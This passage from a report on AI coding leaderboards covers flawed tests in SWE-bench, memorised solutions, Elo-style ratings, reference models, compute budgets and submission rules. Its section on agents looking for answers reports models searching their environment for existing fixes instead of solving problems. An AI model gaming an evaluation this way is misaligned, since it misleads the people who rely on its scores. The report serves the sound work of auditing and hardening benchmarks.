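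Submissions can also be similar without any cheating. The footstep contest gave every team the same baseline program, so honest teams that changed little in it could have produced similar files. On a coding leaderboard, two unrelated entrants may build agents on the same open model and get nearly identical programs. A match is a good reason to ask for code and logs, but not enough for a penalty. Organisers should write the right to request these into the rules before the contest starts, since a suspected entrant has little reason to agree afterwards.

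Leaderboards that choose and run the models themselves, as SWE-rebench does, mostly avoid the problem because no one can open extra accounts to submit more entries. A provider could still offer nearly the same model under two names.

### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Even if every entrant obeys the limit, the score can be wrong because the tests are wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the 138. Three experts had already reviewed each of the benchmark's 500 problems before its release in 2024 to prevent such flaws.

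More than a third of the audited problems had tests that required a particular implementation. In one, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. Nearly a fifth had tests for features that the description left out. For example, a developer had fixed three bugs in one change, and the tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only one.

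The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The true share could be higher, because the engineers looked only at problems that a strong model often failed. They left out the problems that models appear to solve, which are the ones that a test that accepts wrong programs would mostly affect.

OpenAI also found that models had learned some of the problems and solutions in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Remembering a problem this way helps a model pass tests that check unstated details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem benchmark. While solving one of them, it referred in its written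 reasoning to a detail from the project's later release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then reviewed these tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. In a separate review, five engineers per task put the number at 249. The faults included overly strict tests, incomplete or misleading descriptions, and tests so weak that an unfinished solution could pass.

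Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed a good number of broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses or memorised solutions could explain those passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied existing solutions.

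Live leaderboards also take their problems from GitHub issues with the developers' own tests, but have less time to review them. Having five engineers check each of 57 new problems would take 285 reviews a month. An organiser can reduce the work by having a model flag suspicious problems first, preferably an open model running offline so that no provider sees the problems early.

### Why a wrong test does more harm with one attempt

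Suppose 20 of a board's 200 problems have descriptions that a good programmer could read in two ways, and the tests accept only one reading. A model that could otherwise solve all 20 picks the accepted reading half the time. With one attempt per problem, it loses 10 problems on average, or 5 percentage points. With three independent attempts, it fails an eighth of the 20 on average and loses about 1.3 percentage points. If it sees each verdict and switches to the other reading after a rejection, it solves all 20 within two attempts.

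Averaging several samples from each entry, as recommended earlier for reducing noise, doesn't help here because the average loss stays at 5 points however many samples the organiser draws. A rival that happens to have learned the expected reading loses nothing, so the flaw can put it 5 points ahead of an equally capable model.

Tests that are too weak let faulty programs pass, and every extra attempt gives such a program another chance. Allowing only one attempt minimises that risk, so it is especially important to check for tests that are too strict. Organisers can start with problems that every entry failed, and with those that strong entries failed and weak ones solved. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes researchers who use statistical methods of this kind to find questions with unusual results. One benchmark they examined accepted "$5" but marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00"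 as wrong. In another example, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on a benchmark before corrections and second after them.

Because of such changes, organisers should rescore every entry after a repair, as the LLM Olympiad proposal would require. Suppose one entrant on a 200-problem board complains about a strict test, and the corrected version turns four of that entrant's failures into passes. The same correction would give a rival six more passes. If the organiser rescores only the entrant who complained, that entrant gains two percentage points and the rival misses out on three. Some entries may also lose points, because a program that passed a weak test can fail a better one.

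Rescoring stored programs isn't enough if the problem description was misleading, because the models wrote those programs for the wrong task. Rewriting the description and running the models again would give them a second attempt at a problem they have already seen, so it is safer to drop the problem for all models.

Errors in the scoring formula can also change the winner. In the industrial-agent contest that Patel and colleagues studied, one component was supposed to make up 10% of each track's score. The organisers scored it from 0 to 1 and the other components from 0 to 100, so it contributed at most 0.05 points. The winner led by about 0.23 points, but correcting the scale would have put the second-placed team ahead by about 0.13 points.

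### When agents look for the answer

A coding agent can also pass a correct test on its first attempt by finding someone else's solution instead of solving the problem. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested how often models try to do this. Nine models each worked three times on 20 problems from large open-source projects that did not appear in existing benchmarks. Gui blocked network access and removed every known copy of the answers from the environment.

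Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. The searches were rare on easy problems and more common on hard ones, and they occurred on all but two of the 20 problems. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, for which Gui recorded only one search, on a problem where such a search was a normal part of the work. The study didn't include OpenAI's models.

Gui believes the models learned this habit during training, in environments where the answer was sometimes available. That is plausible, but the study observed finished models and didn't test how they learned it. Some of the searches could also have been ordinary debugging. The results still show that using new problems doesn't prevent the behaviour, and that it is most common on the problems that best separate good models.

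A submission limit can't stop a model from copying a working fix, because copying takes only one attempt. To prevent it, the organiser needs a sealed environment with no internet connection and no copy of the solution inside. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the organiser can seal the container where the agent runs its commands and allow only messages to and from the model. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) combines a submission limit with other protections. Entrants submit software that runs offline on hidden tests, and the organisers check compliance after the deadline.

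Logs are also necessary because an organiser may not know that the environment has a leak. *Recall, not reasoning*, by the security company Endor Labs, gives an example from the company's own leaderboard. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.8, initially scored 24.7% on security tests, overtaking the leader's 23.5%. Staff then inspected the solved tasks, found weaknesses in the scoring and signs of leaked material, and revised the score to 20.7%. Other scores changed by different amounts. The score for Claude Opus 4.8 in another tool fell by 9 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose by 1.

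When automatic log review reports a violation, an organiser should have a person confirm it before removing the result. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark for machine-learning engineering, used GPT-4o mini to look for rule violations in the runs that had won medals. The model flagged several runs, but human reviewers found no violations in any of them. Current models should do better, but a person should still check their reports.

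The rules also need to settle what happens when an agent searches for the answer to a problem. If the agent found nothing and then solved the problem itself, its result is a valid measure of coding ability, and the organiser should count it and report the search beside it. If the agent found the answer, the organiser should count the problem as failed when the rules clearly prohibited such searches. If the environment leaked the answer, the organiser should drop the problem for everyone, since other entries may have used the same leak without leaving clear traces.

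### A checklist for readers

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should include the results of any review of the problems, the requirements that are tested but missing from the problem descriptions, the checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems. Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders currently can't check.

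OpenAI's audits fall short of this standard because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its findings but not the labels for individual tasks. Readers know that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, but they can't exclude those tasks and recalculate any model's score.

Ganhotra's proposal mainly covers the problems and tests. Readers also need to know how the organisers handled the entries, so the checklist below includes that. If an answer is missing, the ranking may still be right, but readers have to take that part on trust.

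| What to look for | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|
| A review of the tests, with the number of problems removed and the reasons | Correct programs may fail, and faulty ones may pass |
| A list of requirements that the tests check but the descriptions omit | Models that remember the original solution have an advantage |
| Problem dates, training cutoffs and other checks for leaked solutions | A high score may reflect memory |
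| A second score on the cleanest problems | Readers can't tell whether the flaws change the order |
| The number of attempts, scoring runs and variants behind each score | The published score may be the luckiest of many |
| One limit for all accounts and teams under common control | An entrant can buy more chances with more accounts |
| Proof that entries were fixed before anyone saw the problems | Entrants may have tuned their entries to the test |
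| A sealed environment and human-reviewed logs | Agents may have found answers instead of working them out |
| Results for every entry on every problem, with a dated list of corrections | Nobody outside can test a lead or confirm that the organisers rescored everyone |
| Error bars and declared ties | A difference of one place may be noise |

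## Comparing entrants fairly across rounds, budgets and kinds of access

Even with sound tests and honest entrants, a live leaderboard can be unfair in two ways. Entries scored in different months are tested on different problems, and one month's set may be easier than another's. Entrants also have very different amounts of computing power for their one attempt.

### Rating a model against problems of known difficulty

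Elo ratings, which began in chess, can correct for easier and harder months. Codeforces rates its contestants and its problems on the same scale, and a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. For a model rated r and a problem rated d, the chance of a solution is:

1 / (1 + 10^((d − r) / 400))

A model rated 1800 therefore has a 50% chance on an 1800 problem and a 91% chance on a 1400 problem.

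Suppose half of June's problems are rated 1400 and half 1800, while July's are split evenly between 1800 and 2200. Larch, a model rated 1800, enters in June and solves about 70% of them. Maple, rated 2000, enters in July. It has a 76% chance of solving each problem in the easier half and a 24% chance in the harder half, so it solves about 50% overall. Larch's raw score is about 20 points higher, although Maple is the stronger model.

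In practice, the organiser knows the results and has to infer the rating from them. The most likely rating is the one at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. If Maple solves 50 of July's 100 problems, that rating is 2000. Zheng and colleagues use this method for LiveCodeBench Pro, but they start from a bell curve of plausible ratings, because otherwise a model that solved nothing would have a rating of minus infinity.

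CodeElo instead calculates a rating from the model's place among the human contestants. Suppose a contest has 900 people rated 1400 and 100 rated 2000. By the same formula, about 82 of the first group and 76 of the second should finish ahead of a model rated 1800. A model that finishes behind 158 people therefore gets a rating of about 1800. CodeElo averages these ratings over 54 contests. *CodeForces* (2025), an early version of the CodeElo paper, reports ratings for 34 models.

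Zheng and colleagues say that their rating rewards a model for solving harder problems than another model with the same pass rate. Under their formula, this is true only if the two models attempted different problems, because the ratings of entries that attempted the same set depend only on how many problems each one solved. Ratings therefore can't change the order within a round, but they are useful for comparing entries from different rounds.

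Comparisons between entries from different months are imprecise. With 57 problems like July's, a rating has a standard error of about 54 points, so two entries would have to differ by about 150 points for the gap to be significant at the 5% level.

### Where human ratings mislead

DeepSeek first reported a Codeforces rating of 2029 for its R1 model, but a later report gave 1530 for the same version. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of such gaps by using the rank method to test five models on recent Codeforces contests.

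One cause is the order of submissions. If a model writes several programs for a problem, its penalty depends on whether it submits the correct one first or last. This changed one model's rating in one contest by 394 points. The average effect was much smaller, rising from 17 to 70 points for DeepSeek v3.1 as the number of programs per problem increased. Allowing only one attempt removes this effect.

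Luck still changes ratings from one run to the next. MiniMax-M2's average rating over eight contests was 1832 in its first run and 1503 in its second. In one very hard contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its two ratings differed by 1,348 points.

The choice of contests also affects ratings, but the published results conflict on the direction. Codeforces sorts its contests into divisions, from Division 1 for experts to Division 4 for beginners. In *When Elo Lies*, DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4. On LiveCodeBench Pro, by contrast, ten models averaged 1422 in Division 4 and 1146 in Division 2. *When Elo Lies* used only two contests per division, so chance may explain part of the conflict. Calculating ratings from rank may explain more, because many people solve nearly every problem in an easy contest, so one failure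 lowers a model's rank by many places.

Both methods assume that problems are as hard for models as they are for people, which is often untrue. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had an overall rating of 2116 on LiveCodeBench Pro but only about 1500 on interactive problems, where the program exchanges messages with the judge. A month with many interactive problems would lower its rating even if the model hadn't changed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that human difficulty and model difficulty diverge further as a model reasons for longer, so the assumption may be becoming less accurate.

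Speed also makes ratings harder to compare. Zheng and colleagues estimate that assuming models type infinitely fast raised some reported ratings by 200 to 300 points. They consider their own method neutral because it ignores time. But a problem's rating reflects how often people solve it before a contest ends, and models don't face that time pressure, so some of their advantage probably remains.

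The rating scale can also drift. On recent contests, o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points within a few rounds. Zheng and colleagues suggest that problem setters had begun choosing tasks that models handle badly, to stop contestants from using models to cheat. Contamination of the older contests could produce the same pattern, and so could cheating, because contestants who solve a problem with a model lower that problem's rating.

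### Running the same reference models in every round

GitHub issues have no human ratings, so the organiser can rerun a few frozen models as references in every round. If their scores fall, the new problems are probably harder.

Suppose the reference models average 60% in June and 50% in July. Their odds, meaning the ratio of passes to failures, fell from 1.5 to 1, so the organiser multiplies each July entry's odds by 1.5. A score of 65% in July then corresponds to about 74% in June, and 95% to about 97%. This is better than adding ten points to every July score, which would turn 95% into an impossible 105%.

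The number of references affects the precision. The table uses the variances from the earlier paired-comparison example, with 57 problems per round and five samples per problem.

| Comparison between two entries | Standard error of the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Different rounds, no correction | 7.9 |
| Different rounds, one reference model | 6.3 |
| Different rounds, five reference models | 4.9 |
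| Same round | 4.4 |

The first row assumes that the rounds differ only by chance. If problems are steadily getting harder, the error without a correction is larger.

The best evidence that references work comes from human votes rather than code. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) followed 18 frozen models on a platform where users compare two answers. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Subtracting the monthly change measured on the other frozen models reduced this average to 0.19 points, so nearly all the drift came from the voters. On a coding leaderboard, the shared change would come from the problems, and the same subtraction should work if new problems affect all models about equally.

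Reference models have a practical advantage on a live board, because a model frozen before the problems existed can't have trained on them. Open-weight models are the safest choice, since a provider can withdraw a closed one. But references soon become too weak. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) uses questions that a pool of models, frozen on August 24, 2026, answered correctly 47% to 75% of the time. By October 14, 22 of the 108 models on the board scored above that range. The questions still ranked the models properly, but a reference that solves almost nothing is little help in judging whether new problems are harder for the leaders. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes the same weakness in calibrated sets of problems, which measure a model's ability poorly if it lies outside the range of the models used for calibration.

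Organisers should therefore replace references one at a time, and run the old and new ones together for at least one round. They should use several references, because the choice of reference affects the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale, found that its estimates varied somewhat when it changed the benchmark that fixes the scale. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links different sets of questions through thousands of shared models, far more than a live board could rerun each month.

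Scores from before and after a change of harness can't be compared directly either. SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of its minimal agent are not necessarily comparable, partly because the models issue their commands differently. The references therefore have to run again after such a change, even if the problems stay the same.

### One attempt can hide a lot of computing

A limit on attempts doesn't restrict what entrants do privately before submitting. If an entrant using model B from the earlier example generates eight programs per problem and can recognise a correct one, its single-attempt score rises from 30% to 94%, using eight times the compute.

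Token use varies widely even when the organiser runs every model the same way. On SWE-rebench in February 2026, Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged about 8.1 million tokens per problem and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 3 million, while GPT-5.4 used the fewest and still finished in the top five. Models that cost more to run don't always get higher ratings. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at maximum reasoning cost about 29 cents per problem and was rated 992, while GPT-4.1 mini cost less than half a cent and was rated 1006.

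Tools may matter as much as the number of attempts. OpenAI reported a rating of around 2700 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts, well above the 2334 mentioned earlier for ten attempts without tools. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the terminal, which lets a model compile its code and test it against a slow but reliable solution. They didn't run the model with tools themselves, so other differences in the setup could account for part of the gap.

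### Caps, published costs and separate tracks

The strictest remedy is a cap on computing. The organiser can easily enforce it by running open models on its own hardware, as in the K Prize, but this excludes closed models and the largest open ones. A cap on tokens allows closed models, but a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. A cap in dollars depends on prices that the providers set. If entrants send in finished programs, the organiser can't enforce any cap, because it can't see how many programs they discarded.

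A leaderboard can publish each entry's cost next to its score without excluding anyone. Princeton's HAL leaderboard does this for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a set of 50 tasks, and marks the agents that are "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. The leader, SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solves 72% of the tasks for about $464. HAL doesn't yet count the discounts some providers give for repeated text, so that figure overstates the cost for anyone who gets them. Published costs help buyers, but if the board sorts by score alone, an entrant with more money can still rank higher by spending more.

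Separate tracks keep entrants with different kinds of access from being ranked together. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) illustrates the problem with comparing scores without them. In September 2026, companies announced scores on the DeepSWE benchmark of 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. These scores do not form a reliable ranking because they come from separate announcements with different and only partly disclosed setups. On another benchmark, AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Marie adds that a company may tune the setup carefully for its new model and take its rivals' scores from older or less favourable runs.

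SWE-bench lists full agents of any design in one ranking and models run in its own minimal agent in another. SWE-rebench runs every model in the same harness, with identical prompts and normally 128,000 tokens of context. Its team acknowledges that tuning the harness to a particular model could raise that model's score. A common harness suits readers who are choosing a model, but a small company that has built a better agent on someone else's model can't enter that agent.

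| Rule | What it makes more equal | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hardware, offline | Computing during the attempt | Closed models and the largest open ones |
| Cap on tokens or dollars | Use or spending per problem | Models that need long reasoning |
| Cost beside the score | Nothing, but readers can judge value for money | Nobody is excluded, but small budgets still rank lower |
| Common harness | Prompts and tools | Agent builders, and models tuned to another harness |
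| Tracks for open models, closed models and full agents | The kind of system compared | Mixed systems that fit no track, and entrants in tracks with few rivals |
| Academic entries only | The kind of institution | Companies and independent developers |

Since November 18, 2025, the SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual leaderboards have accepted submissions only from academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications, according to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*.

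### Who entered SWE-bench

*What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) shows how many entrants such a rule affects. It covers all 79 entries on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, and all 133 on SWE-bench Verified as of September 18, 2025. Martinez and Franch identified the people behind each entry from the submission files, company websites, papers and LinkedIn. The 212 entries came from 77 submitters, 45 of them companies.

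| Submitters on SWE-bench Verified | Entries | Submitters | Median score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 42 | 5 | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| Academic and industry together | 13 | 10 | 46.2% | 64.6% |
| Small companies (under 50 employees) | 33 | 17 | 53.2% | 74.4% |
| Large publicly traded companies | 25 | 8 | 42.4% | 76.8% |
| Other companies | 16 | 9 | Not combined | 75.2% |

The other four entries came from two open-source communities and two unidentified submitters. The academic median is misleadingly low because Princeton University submitted the same simple agent with 21 different models, including weak ones. On the Lite board, a collaboration between academic institutions held first place with 60.3%, just ahead of a small company with 60%. Two independent developers entered Lite, scoring at most 30.3%, and none entered Verified.

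Most of these entrants depended on a few providers. The best Verified entry, from the software company EPAM, used Claude 4 Sonnet. Almost every entry above 70% used a Claude 4 model. The exceptions combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet with other companies' models and scored at most 70.6%. The best entry built only on open models scored 69.6%. Eighteen entries didn't say which model they used.

Open code was much more common than open models. Of the 133 Verified entries, 82 had public code, and many of those ran on closed models. The best score was 75.2% with open code and 76.8% with closed code. Organizers of an "open" track therefore have to state whether "open" refers to the agent's code, the model's weights or both.

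### Whom strict limits favour

Submission limits may help large laboratories, partly because a laboratory can collect its own fresh problems, compare many versions on them in private and use its only entry on the one that scores best. Suppose two entrants each have ten versions whose true pass rates have a standard deviation of two points, with scores that correlate at 0.5. An entrant with 2,000 private problems will on average choose a version 2.9 points better than its typical one. With 100 private problems, the gain is only 1.5 points, because noise often gives a weaker version the top score. An entrant who can afford only one version gains nothing from private testing of this kind. Frequent public scores would give small entrants some of the feedback they can't produce themselves.

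Old problems narrow this gap because anyone can practise on them. Using SWE-rebench's 860 published tasks would raise the gain to about 2.7 points. But testing ten versions on all of them would take 8,600 runs, or roughly $80,000 at HAL's cost of about $9 per task for its leading agent. Martinez and Franch also describe the price of closed models as a barrier, especially for academics, although they didn't measure costs.

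The argument that submission limits help small entrants rests on what happens without limits. On Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues found many private variants from large companies but none from academic labs. A limit of one entry removes the luck gained by choosing the best-scoring of many variants. Private practice gives a different kind of advantage, because it improves the entry itself and the higher score reflects what users get.

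SWE-bench's public entries don't show large companies submitting far more often than others. Large publicly traded companies averaged about three entries each on Verified and small companies about two, while three academic institutions submitted 39 between them. However, these figures leave out private trials. Martinez and Franch warn that submitters may test several models and publish only the best result, but they have no count of how often this happens.

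Nobody seems to have compared the same coding leaderboard before and after it introduced a strict limit, so the net effect on small entrants is still disputed. The K Prize's lone winner doesn't settle the question, because that contest also restricted hardware and models. The arithmetic supports combining a strict limit with help for practice. An organiser can publish each retired problem set with its tests and harness, and offer small teams free runs on it.

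SWE-rebench runs every model at its own expense, with API credits from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, MiniMax and StepFun. This spares entrants the cost of scoring but makes the leaderboard partly dependent on companies it ranks. Organisers who accept such credits should disclose the amounts and offer every entry the same number of runs.
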